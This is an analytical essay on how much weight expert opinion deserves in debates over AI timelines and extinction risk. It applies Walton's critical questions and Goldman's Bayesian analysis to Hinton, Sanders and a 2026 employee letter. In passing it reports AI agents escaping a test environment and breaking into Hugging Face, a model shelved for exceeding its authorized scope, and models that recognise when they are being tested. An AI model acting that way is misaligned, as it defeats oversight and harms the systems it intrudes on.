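# Expert Opinion and Argument in Disputes about AI Timelines and Risk

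## What is an argument from authority, and how is it used about AI?

To argue from authority is to conclude that a claim is true, or at least more probable, on the grounds that a person of standing believes it. People rely on such arguments when they cannot check a claim themselves, as when a patient accepts a diagnosis. These arguments are common in disputes about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), which mainly concern when very capable AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Nobody can yet check an answer against events, so participants often cite what leading researchers believe. Others object that only the arguments count, and that the appeal to authority is a well-known fallacy.

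On 22 November 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds in almost every field. According to Common Dreams, he cited Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist. If leading scientists fear that AI will escape human control, Sanders asked, shouldn't the country do everything it can to prevent that? The reporter added that Hinton puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%. Ten days later Sanders gave the figure himself, in a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *'AI Is A National Emergency'*. He asked people not to rely on his own opinion: "I am not an expert. But I do listen to the experts."

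This is deference, which means adopting a source's opinion because the source holds it, without relying on one's own assessment of the reasons. Sanders (2026) had done the same in September in *Pause AI Development NOW*, where he introduced his account of a hacking incident at OpenAI with the words "I am not a computer scientist, but here is what I have been told". Assessing the reasons means judging a claim by the considerations for and against it, whoever puts them forward. Most people do some of each. The December statement also mentioned a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks and an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's healthcare system, and a listener can weigh those incidents without relying on Hinton's opinion.

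Written out, the inference from Hinton's opinion runs as follows.

- Premise 1: Hinton is an expert on AI.
- Premise 2: The chance that AI will wipe out humanity is a question within that subject.
- Premise 3: Hinton puts this chance at 10–20%.
- Conclusion: The chance is 10–20%.

Sanders's call for a pause also depends on the premise that a country facing a chance of that size should stop building the technology, and Hinton's expertise does not support that premise.

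The premises of an argument from authority could all be true and the conclusion false, because experts make mistakes. LibreTexts' *Evaluating Claims to Expertise*, a textbook chapter, therefore classes such arguments as deductively invalid but often inductively strong, and stronger the more the authorities agree. Hinton's claim differs from most textbook examples, such as an astronomer's statement that Pluto is not a planet, because it gives a probability, so a listener who defers to him adopts a degree of belief. It would also be hard to show that he was wrong, since humanity's survival over the next fifty years would be compatible with the chance having been 15%.

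### Locke's argument from modesty

Locke criticized arguments from authority in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), where he gave them the Latin name *argumentum ad verecundiam*, literally the argument from modesty. He described a speaker who cites someone whose learning, eminence or power has earned a reputation, so that anyone who keeps objecting looks insolent. Locke argued that a person's unwillingness to contradict a great man, out of respect, does not show that the great man is right. In his view, only proofs drawn from the foundations of knowledge or probability bring real instruction.

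Locke's complaint is a fair criticism of a social pressure that still exists. The philosopher Douglas Walton argued in *Appeal to Expert Opinion* (1997) that challenging scientific opinion has become as hard as questioning religious authority once was. Locke's objection applies to a listener who accepts Hinton's figure out of embarrassment, but it has little force against one who accepts it because someone who has spent decades on neural networks probably knows something about them. Later logic textbooks nonetheless listed the appeal to authority as a fallacy, often without distinguishing the two cases.

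### Walton's six questions

The modern view is that appeals to expertise are defeasible, meaning they give a reason to accept the conclusion until someone raises a specific doubt. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, explains this with an example from the philosopher John Pollock. An observer believes an object is red because it looks red, then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. The observer no longer has that reason to think the object is red, but it may still be red. Pollock called this kind of discovery an undercutter, and contrasted it with a rebutter, which gives a reason to think the conclusion is false. People arguing about AI often miss the difference. A critic who shows that Hinton is not a reliable guide to extinction risk has removed one reason to believe the risk is 10–20%, but has given no reason to believe it is small.

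Walton pairs the argument from expert opinion with six critical questions. Once someone asks one of them, the conclusion no longer stands until the proponent answers adequately, and each good answer strengthens the argument. He acknowledges, however, that only some questions defeat the argument merely by being asked, while others need supporting evidence. It seems reasonable to ask what a figure is based on without having any evidence, but less reasonable to hint without evidence that a scientist is dishonest.

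*How credible is the expert as a source?* Hinton is a credible source. He won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that made machine learning with neural networks possible, and today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

*Is he an expert in the field to which the claim belongs?* This is much less clear. Hinton knows how neural networks learn. The chance of extinction depends on that, but also on how systems that do not yet exist will behave, how lethal an engineered virus could be and how governments will react to early warnings. No one is an expert in all of these, and Hinton's expertise covers only part of what the estimate requires.

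*What did he assert that implies the claim?* Sanders's words in November concerned AI "becoming independent of human control", which is a different event from extinction, and the percentage in that article came from the reporter. In December Sanders attributed to Hinton a 10–20% chance of extinction "in a few decades". Yet in September Hinton had told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10% chance within one decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reported. The two figures are consistent only under certain assumptions. If the risk were 10% in every decade, the chance would be 1 − 0.9² = 19% over two decades and 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, over three, which is above the range Sanders quoted. Hinton may expect later decades to be safer, or he may have changed his mind. He also committed himself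 to less by calling the estimate not unreasonable than he would have by offering it as his own.

*Is he personally reliable?* Walton's more detailed questions concern bias, honesty and conscientiousness. Common Dreams' *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development* (2026) notes that Hinton quit Google so that he could warn of the risks. That is decent evidence that he believes the figure, but not that the figure is right. The question is harder to answer for other people in Sanders's December statement, who include the heads of Anthropic and xAI and the chief AI officer of Meta, because they have a commercial stake. Observers disagree about which way that stake biases them. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that the industry's fear was "not a marketing stunt". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that the Meta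 executive's warning contained no offer to slow down. A whole profession can also be biased, a problem that Marin's *The Appeal to Expert Opinion in Contexts of Political Deliberation* discusses alongside Walton's method.

*Do other experts agree?* In April 2026 Sanders convened four researchers from the United States, Canada and China, and all four said that warnings such as Hinton's were not overstated. One of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, put the risk of civilizational collapse at "a lot higher than 20%", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, a figure that the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) tried to explain to a newly alarmed public. These opinions are limited evidence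 of wider agreement, because a senator chose the panel and people who work on AI safety are more likely than their colleagues to worry about AI risk. Others dissent in both directions. The cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein said in November that there is no risk of superintelligence arriving, though the question of whether AI is within her field applies at least as strongly to her as to Hinton. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die. A survey of researchers chosen without regard to their opinions would answer Walton's question better than any list of quotations.

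*Does the assertion rest on evidence?* Hinton says of the probability of extinction that "nobody knows how to estimate it". He thinks extinction is possible because a system cleverer than people could manipulate them by talking, design viruses or carry out devastating cyberattacks. These are reasons to reject a figure of zero, but they do not favour 10% over 3% or 40%, and he does not appear to claim that they do.

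A weaker version of the argument holds up under Walton's questions. A well-informed and apparently sincere scientist considers human extinction from AI a real possibility and, when pressed for a number, will accept an estimate near 10%. That is worth knowing, but it is a weaker claim than "the chance is 10–20%".

### Pinker, Yang and the smartest people in the world

The psychologist Steven Pinker judged a similar inference more harshly in his book *Rationality* (2021). His example comes from Andrew Yang, who sought the Democratic nomination for US president in 2020. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* records Yang's claim that one in three American workers would lose their jobs to automation within twelve years. His campaign attributed the prediction to "the smartest people in the world". Pinker called this a mild example of the argument from authority, which he counts among the informal fallacies.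 He also mentioned Nobel laureates who held foolish beliefs outside their own subjects, including beliefs in telepathy and astrology.

Readers discussed the passage in the comments on *A Review of Steven Pinker's New Book on Rationality*, on the forum LessWrong. One objected that appeals to authority are not weak in general. As an example of a very good one, the reader offered the argument that you will probably fail to predict Microsoft's share price because professionals say it is hard to predict. The same reader suspected that Yang had spoken to the heads of large technology companies, who make decisions about automation, and thought their opinions were at least some evidence. Yang did talk as if he were passing on what insiders knew, telling MIT Technology Review that everyone working in technology was well aware of what was coming for truck drivers and call-centre workers.

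Another reader defended Pinker, arguing that any nonsense could follow the words "the smartest people in the world now predict", because the phrase gives no names and so leaves nothing to check. The reader proposed calling this fault an argument from *illusory* authority. Walton would probably have sympathised, since he lists the unnamed expert among the most common defects of everyday appeals to expertise. The problem with Yang's sentence is less that it relies on authority than that it conceals which authority. Sanders's use of Hinton is better in this respect because it gives a name, a number and a rough period. But in his December statement, Sanders also said that "most scientists" believe AI could surpass human intelligence in the very near future, which is much closer to Yang's sentence.

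### Some evidence, strong evidence, or the last word

Pinker and his critics were partly addressing different questions. The critics maintained that expert opinion is some evidence, and Pinker's examples show that it isn't conclusive. Both can be right, but a listener deciding how worried to be needs to know whether expert opinion is strong evidence, and neither point establishes that.

Calling Hinton's opinion *some* evidence means only that the risk is more probable given his opinion than without it. For that to be true, people in his position need only be somewhat more likely to be alarmed when there is real danger than when there is none. The ratio of those two probabilities measures the strength of the evidence. Even the opinions of Yang's anonymous advisers might count as evidence by this standard.

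*Strong* evidence should change a listener's beliefs a lot, and people disagree about whether expert opinion is that strong. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi, as Walton reports, holds that an expert's word gives weak support or none, because studies have found experts only slightly more accurate than chance. Walton also cites the journalist David Freedman's conclusion that about two thirds of the findings in leading medical journals turned out to be wrong. Publication could still be strong evidence at that error rate. If a medical hypothesis had a 5% chance of being true before publication and a third of published ones hold up, publication has raised its probability more than sixfold. But such figures do show that credentials alone cannot establish that an expert's opinion is strong evidence, and that its strength will vary by subject.

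Almost nobody explicitly argues that expert opinion *settles* the matter. Walton considers this the truly fallacious version of the argument because it treats the expert as beyond question. Sanders also rejected it, telling the Senate that perhaps his critics were right and AI would turn out well, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). A critic who replies that experts have often been wrong is therefore refuting a claim Sanders did not make. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and go from saying that Hinton's view is evidence to treating his 10–20% estimate as a measured quantity.

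### Dates, dangers and policies

How much to trust an expert also depends on the subject, and people cite AI researchers on at least three kinds of question.

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. It is most useful when it gives probabilities for different dates, such as a 20% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. "The very near future" is too vague to count as a timeline in this sense, because it would be hard to judge afterwards whether the forecast was good.

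Another is the probability of catastrophe. Much of that debate concerns existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Hinton's figure is for extinction. Tegmark's higher figure is for the collapse of civilization, which would count as existential only if humanity never recovered, so the two figures do not directly contradict each other. A timeline also does not determine the risk, since someone may expect superhuman AI within five years and think it will be safe, or expect it in fifty and think it will be fatal.

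Policy differs from both, since it involves values as well as facts. Suppose two legislators accept Hinton's 10%. One votes for a pause. The other votes against it, because it would delay cures for diseases that are killing people now, or because she fears that China would build superintelligence first. A third legislator thinks the risk is only 1% and votes for the pause anyway. They disagree partly about whether an American pause would lower the danger if other countries carried on, which is a factual question about international politics, on which a pioneer of neural networks has no special standing. The rest of their disagreement is about how much present benefit people should give up to avoid a small chance of losing everything. Sanders answered that by saying he would "rather be safe than sorry". Many people would agree with him, but this is his own premise, which Hinton's expertise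 does not support.

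## When is an expert's opinion evidence?

The likelihood ratio of an expert's opinion measures how strongly the opinion supports a claim. A worked example shows how to use the ratio.

Suppose a listener gives a 10% chance, her prior, to the claim that by 2030 AI will do most of the research needed to build better AI. She then hears an expert assert it, and this expert would assert it with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. Out of 1,000 claims like this one, 100 would be true, and the expert would assert 60 of those and 270 of the 900 false ones. Since 60 of the 330 assertions would be correct, the listener should now give the claim a chance of 60/330, or about 18%. She can get the same answer faster with odds. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.3, or 2, and multiplying her prior odds of 1 to 9 by 2 gives 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2/11.

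These numbers are invented, and we could at best guess them for a real expert on AI. But for a given starting probability, how far the listener moves depends only on their ratio. An expert who seldom commits herself, and would assert the claim with probability 0.06 if it were true and 0.03 if it were false, moves the listener just as far as the original expert. One who would assert it with probability 0.95 if true and 0.90 if false moves the listener only from 10% to 10.5%, although he would almost never miss a real development. Silence is also evidence, since the claim's probability would fall from 10% to 6% if the original expert considered it and declined to assert it.

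A second expert of the same kind who agrees with the first makes the claim more likely to be true if the two are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, learning one's opinion doesn't help us predict the other's. The second expert then asserts 60% of the 60 true claims that the first asserted (36) and 30% of the 270 false ones (81), so the chance that a claim they both assert is true rises to 36/117, or 31%. If she merely repeats the first expert, she asserts all 330 claims, and the chance stays at 18%.

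How the listener came to hear from the expert also matters. Suppose a campaigner can approach 20 independent experts of this kind and needs only one to endorse his claim. Even if the claim is false, the chance that at least one will endorse it is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9%. The news that *some* expert agrees with him therefore has a ratio of almost exactly 1. The same problem affects any panel whose members a politician picked and any list of alarming quotations.

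### Goldman on followers

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) proved a general version of the point about repetition. In *Experts*, he asked whether a novice faced with two disagreeing experts should side with whichever one more colleagues agree with. He had doubts, based on two examples. A guru's disciples believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion. And a rumour does not become more credible when a fourth person repeats it, if all four heard it from the same source.

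Write H for the claim, X for "the first expert believes H" and Y for "the second expert believes H". The likelihood ratio for the first expert alone is

P(X | H) / P(X | not-H).

For both together it is P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not-H). The probability of two things happening is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first, so this equals

[P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H)].

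The second bracket contains everything the second expert adds. For a blind follower, both probabilities in it are 1, so the bracket equals 1 and drops out. It also drops out if Y agrees with X only 80% of the time but is just as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right, because the bracket is then 0.8/0.8. Goldman called such a person a *non-discriminating reflector* of X, and showed that the reflector's agreement adds nothing to X's opinion. To add something, Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. If she agrees 80% of the time when X is right and 60% when X is wrong, the bracket is 1.33 and the listener in the example goes from 18% to 23%.

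Goldman described two ways a second expert can meet this condition. She may reach her belief without relying on the first expert, as when two scientists run separate experiments. Or she may start from his reasons, look for objections he never considered, and agree only after she has answered them. Because scientists criticize one another, Goldman allowed that a novice may often presume some independence among them, though not complete independence. The philosopher John Pollock had suggested to him that a listener who knows nothing to the contrary could treat each expert's opinion as independent of the others'. Goldman replied that two people in the same field have very commonly been influenced by the same third person, even when neither has influenced the other.

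This is why a small group can outweigh a large one. Three independent experts who assert H, each with a ratio of 2, give a combined ratio of 8. A guru who denies H with a ratio of one half lowers that to 4, and a hundred disciples who only echo him don't lower it further.

In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady (2006) accepted that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but denied Goldman's general principle that opinions which are not independent count only once. He argued that Goldman's formal argument for the principle relies on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples of the guru and the rumour do not make it convincing. He used economists' work on information cascades, in which people copy earlier choices, to explain what he thought Goldman had nearly got right. He ended with a qualified defence of going by the numbers.

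A copied opinion can be informative because people choose whom to copy. Suppose a listener thinks X is equally likely to be a good judge, who asserts such claims with probability 0.8 if they are true and 0.2 if they are false, or to be tossing a coin. X's assertion alone has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9, and should raise her credence in the claim from 10% to 17%. Y, who knows nothing about AI but has followed X's career closely, then repeats his opinion, which she would do only if he were a good judge. The two assertions together have a ratio of 4, so the listener's credence should be 31%. Y has added no judgment of her own about the claim, but her decision to copy X is evidence about his record.

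Goldman's algebra still holds in this example, since from the listener's position Y is more likely to echo X when X is right. But it doesn't follow that Y's opinion adds nothing just because Y got it from X. The listener needs to know whether the followers had any way to tell a good leader from a bad one, and whether they know anything about him that she doesn't. Hinton's reputation is public, so one more admirer tells her very little that is new.

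### How many independent experts is a crowd worth?

Forecasters of AI usually give dates or probabilities, and most of them are neither clones nor strangers to one another. A standard formula covers this middle case. Suppose n experts each estimate the year in which AI will reach some level of ability, and each estimate is the true year plus an error that averages out at zero. Every error has the same variance, σ², which measures its typical size. Every pair of errors has the same correlation r, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The average of the n estimates then has a variance of

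σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

If the errors were unrelated, the average of m estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of experts:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

With r = 0.2, a group of 1,580 experts counts as 1,580/316.8, or about five. The table gives the effective number for other values.

| Correlation r | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,580 experts |
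|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,580 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 94 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

However large the group, the effective number never exceeds 1/r, which is five when r = 0.2. In that case, the first ten experts account for most of the effective number, and the other 1,570 together add less than 1.5. Even five independent experts can be strong evidence, though. If five experts like the one in the opening example independently asserted the claim, the listener's confidence in it would rise from 10% to 78%.

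The value of 0.2 for r is an assumption, and the formula is very sensitive to it. A survey on a single question can't be used to estimate r, however many people respond. Suppose every respondent expects investment in AI to keep growing, and it collapses. Their dates will all be too early by a similar amount, but the spread between the dates will look the same as if they had been right. To estimate r, researchers would need many questions that the same experts had answered and whose answers are now known. They could then check whether, on questions where one expert guessed too early, the others tended to as well. Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores would work, but the correlation might be higher for forecasts of 2050, because experts have less evidence and rely on the same few arguments.

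### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the technical methods and governance that would let the world control the speed of automated AI development. The list of signatories that the GitHub user akrolsmir copied that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) had 1,134 entries, including 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

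It is unclear which claim these signatures are evidence for. The request is for a policy, and the main factual claim behind it is that there is "a real risk" of AI development accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The letter does not mention extinction. The seventy signatories who left public comments disagree a good deal. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and thinks survival requires a coordinated slowdown. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not believe the present pace is dangerous yet, and wants only the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google fears that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one.

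The letter's wording made this breadth possible. The blogger thezvi, who supports the letter, considers it "maximally ambiguous on purpose" in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so that people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to this ambiguity. He suspected that the public would take "emerging risks" to mean that summer's hacking incidents, while some signatories had in mind machines that displace humanity. Mild wording attracts more signatures but makes each one less informative. If researchers who think the danger is grave were only one and a half times as likely to sign as those who think it is slight, a signature would be weak evidence even that the signatory is alarmed.

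The signatories also include people who aren't experts, such as recruiters, a content producer and an account executive who sells to the public sector. Using headcounts from LinkedIn, Andrew Trask calculated that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, as thezvi reports. Not signing doesn't mean that the other 96% or so disagreed with the letter. Some had presumably not seen it, some may have feared publicity, and others may have agreed with Soares that it was too soft. Thezvi also judges that far more than 4% of the best-known researchers signed.

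The comments give some evidence that the signatories' opinions share sources. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI argued for urgency by saying that "many experts" think an intelligence explosion is plausible within two years. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, mentioned what "many researchers" consider plausible, and Stephanie Chan of Google pointed to leaders such as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. To the extent that people signed because colleagues they respect were worried, counting both them and those colleagues counts the same opinion twice.

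But most of these people also had reasons of their own. Song's research group tests whether AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses in real software, and she wrote that they now can. Matthew Rahtz of Google had evaluated AI systems for three years and still found the recent pace "a shock". Chan said that in ten years of work, she had repeatedly seen progress move faster than she predicted. This is close to Goldman's second route, in which people hear a common argument and check it against what they know themselves.

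The letter's signatories had also lived through the same few months. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the mood to a series of disclosures. In April Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model could find long-hidden flaws in widely used software, and a week before the letter OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the company Hugging Face. Anyone who follows the news already has this evidence. A thousand engineers alarmed by the break-in add only their professional judgement of it, and they may all err in the same direction.

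Employers' influence is another source of correlation. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the letter's language. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Employees can more easily sign a statement when their boss agrees with it. Still, nine in ten Anthropic employees did not sign one that their chief executive had signed, so they do not simply follow his lead. Some people also signed partly to influence others. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said that the statement helped to establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. That is a good reason to sign, but it would apply even if he thought the risk fairly small.

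The signatures are therefore quite strong evidence of what people inside the companies believe. After July 2026, it would be hard to maintain that only outsiders and activists took runaway AI progress seriously. But the signatures are much weaker evidence that the insiders are right. Nobody can calculate r from a list of names, but if it were anywhere near 0.2, another thousand names would add almost nothing to that evidence.

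### Who joins the field in the first place

Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote beside his signature that he had dedicated his career to AI safety because he believed that highly capable AI could go very well or very badly. There is nothing wrong with this, just as there is nothing wrong with becoming an oncologist because you think cancer matters. But it affects what we can learn from a poll of AI safety researchers, because some of them may have held the beliefs it measures before they entered the field.

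Suppose that some students worry about AI and others don't, for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous it is, such as which books they read. The worried ones become safety researchers and the others go into databases. Twenty years later, 90% of safety researchers say that AI is dangerous. If none of them has changed their mind, 90% would have said so even in a world where AI was safe. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, even though the researchers are all sincere and have many thousands of years of experience between them.

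Conversely, a person who thinks that building advanced AI is reckless is less likely to take a job building it, and more likely to leave one. Polls of engineers at AI companies might therefore show less worry than the respondents' evidence supports, while polls of safety researchers might show more. Nobody knows which effect is larger in a mixed group such as the letter's signatories.

Selection does not make the ratio exactly 1 for real people, because they can change their minds. If a safety researcher has spent ten years looking for reasons to worry less and found none, that is some evidence that such reasons are scarce. How much depends on whether she would have noticed them and felt free to act on them, given that her salary depends on the field and her friends work in it. The opinion of someone who has moved away from an earlier view is stronger evidence. Hinton once thought that general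 AI was decades away and has said that he since shortened his estimate (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). He chose to work on neural networks long before they alarmed him, so his alarm cannot explain why he entered the field.

To measure the effect properly, someone would have to record what people believe when they start out, follow them for years, and compare them with similar people who chose other work. A list of signatories, compiled at one moment, does not allow that comparison.

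### Interests

The same calculation accounts for financial interests. If a speaker's financial interests would lead them to give a warning whether or not it was true, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change how worried the listener is.

Goldman gives the example of a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organizations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. If half the drugs in each group deserved an unfavourable conclusion and no good drug received one, then the company-funded researchers missed 90% of the bad drugs and the nonprofit-funded researchers missed 24%. A report without an unfavourable conclusion would then have a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9, or 1.1, if a company funded it, and 1/0.24, or 4.2, if a nonprofit did. Assuming the same share of bad drugs in each group may be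 unfair to the companies, which may have had better drugs to test. An unfavourable report funded by a company would be very strong evidence, because a good drug would rarely receive one.

People outside the companies have interests too. Goldman warned that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to attract funding, and that outsiders will struggle to detect this. Institutes funded by grants for reducing AI risk have a reason to conclude that AI is risky. But a biased person's warning can still be evidence. Someone who would give a warning with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false provides weak evidence, because the likelihood ratio is 1.5, which is still above 1.

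### Do company leaders exaggerate the danger or play it down?

Some critics accuse the leaders of AI companies of exaggerating the danger, either to advertise how powerful their products are or to obtain regulation that keeps competitors out. Others accuse the same leaders of understating it.

At first glance, the advertising charge is somewhat plausible. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he warned of "superhuman systems that can hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight", in posts quoted by Fortune (2026). An investor might take that as a reason to invest. The regulatory charge appeared as soon as "Pacing the Frontier" did. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, summarized it as incumbents "pulling up the ladder behind them" and named the policy analyst Adam Thierer among the critics. The leading companies do have an interest in regulation, but a mixed one. They would benefit from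 rules that froze the present ranking, but rules that slowed the frontier would hurt them most because they are the companies working there.

Testimony from insiders supports the opposite charge. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and that he had heard the same people express fear privately. In an open letter two years earlier, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, The Hill reported. If such agreements silence people, an absence of warnings is only weak evidence that there is nothing to warn about.

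Public statements can't do much to settle whether AI companies exaggerate the dangers or play them down, because people who believe the first charge can dismiss a frightening statement as advertising, and people who believe the second can dismiss a mild one as public relations. Some statements are harder to dismiss. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered Coxon's posts by conceding that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. This fits the first charge badly, since companies don't usually advertise a product by admitting they don't know how to control it. A better test would compare what the same people say in public and in private. If they exaggerate for effect, they should sound calmer in private, but Coxon reports that they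 sound more afraid. He is only one witness, though, and internal messages disclosed in a lawsuit would be stronger evidence. The two charges could also both be true of one company, if it exaggerated the power of its future systems while keeping quiet about faults in its present ones.

Acts that require a sacrifice are better evidence of belief than words, because people are less willing to perform them for show. In September 2026 the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relayed the news that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its operators authorized. Suppose, with invented figures again, that OpenAI would shelve such a model with probability 0.5 if its leaders really believed it was hard to control, and 0.1 if they only thought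 that saying so was good publicity. The ratio is 5, so a listener who began with even odds should now be 83% confident that the belief was real. A worried interview, which the leaders might give with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, would have raised her confidence only to 53%.

Shelving the model counts against the view that talk of danger at OpenAI is nothing but marketing. It also counts somewhat against the view that the company hides its problems, since a company doing that would more probably have released the model. But this is evidence about only one model and one fault. A company whose leaders thought the idea of human extinction absurd might have made the same decision, because a system that exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and a second incident after the break-in at Hugging Face could have been ruinous.

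By this standard, signing "Pacing the Frontier" required little sacrifice. As some critics pointed out, signatories could keep their jobs and continue the work. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky paraphrased the letter as "Please government, stop the very work I am doing", according to The AI Daily Brief. This is a fair criticism of how little the signatories gave up, but it does not show that they are insincere. They say that a company that slows down alone will be overtaken. Someone who believed that would keep working and ask for a common rule, but someone indifferent to the danger would also keep working, so we can learn little from their staying about which description fits them.

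### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon signed the letter in July while at Anthropic and resigned on 8 September, after four months there. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that employees have to stay for six months before they own their shares, and said, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." This is a good answer to the advertising charge in his own case, but an incomplete one. He gained a very large audience, and he still holds shares in OpenAI, where he worked before, though it is hard to say whether his warning would raise or lower their value.

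The sacrifice is strong evidence that he believes what he wrote. It is much weaker evidence that what he wrote is true, and the interview helps to show why. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He fears that it will, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also described models that know when people are testing them, and pointed to the summer's security incidents. These are serious considerations, but they are largely an argument about incentives plus facts that others had already reported. He did not resign over a secret discovery. (What insiders know and cannot publish is a separate matter, which comes up later.)

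Sincere insiders have been wrong before. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Three years later, "Pacing the Frontier" still said only that AI companies "could be close" to automating their research.

Three of Coxon's former colleagues supported him publicly, including Joe Benton, who called his account "broadly accurate". Their agreement makes it considerably more likely that he described opinion inside Anthropic correctly. It is weaker evidence that the opinion itself is correct, because the four worked in one building on the same models and their judgments are fairly far from independent. Coxon's posts had more than 100 million views within days, compared with about 6 million for a very similar resignation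 statement by Jan Leike of OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg rightly says that this reach does not make Coxon more credible than those who warned before him.

Public resignations are also subject to the selection that affects quotations. An employee who concludes that the danger is overblown keeps working, and the public doesn't hear about it. Lichtenberg counts at least five notable safety-motivated departures or mass statements since 2023. Trask's headcounts for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind add up to about 26,000 people. If one in 5,000 of them would resign with a public warning even when the danger was slight, there would still be about five such resignations.

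## Who, if anyone, is an expert on the future of AI?

Coxon knows things about Anthropic's models that outsiders don't, but that doesn't necessarily make him a good judge of when AI will surpass people, or of what will happen then. Several abilities help answer those questions. Someone who knows how AI systems work can explain why a model makes a particular mistake and guess what a training run ten times larger would achieve. Someone who knows the literature on AI risk can say why a system might resist being switched off, and how critics have answered that argument. A good forecaster may be able to do neither, but she can turn patchy evidence into sound probabilities, so that about a fifth of the events she gives a 20% chance actually happen.

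People with one of these abilities often lack another. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that many highly skilled machine-learning researchers had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, and that those least familiar with the subject were the least worried. Learning the concepts may make people worry, or people who aren't worried may not read about them.

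Goldman, in his article on disagreeing experts, distinguished a strong and a weak sense of "expert". An expert in the strong sense knows an unusual number of truths about a subject, including the answers to its main questions, and can use that knowledge to answer new questions. An expert in the weak sense need only know what evidence exists and what prominent researchers make of it. Goldman allowed the weak sense because two scholars can both master a field's evidence while one is largely wrong about what it shows.

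Many people are experts on the future of AI in the weak sense that they can describe the debate in detail. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, thinks it is effectively zero. Both are experts in this sense, but at least one of them is badly wrong about the danger. An argument from authority needs an expert in the strong sense, someone who is likely to be right, and nobody can yet identify one by checking their answers.

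### When does experience make judgement reliable?

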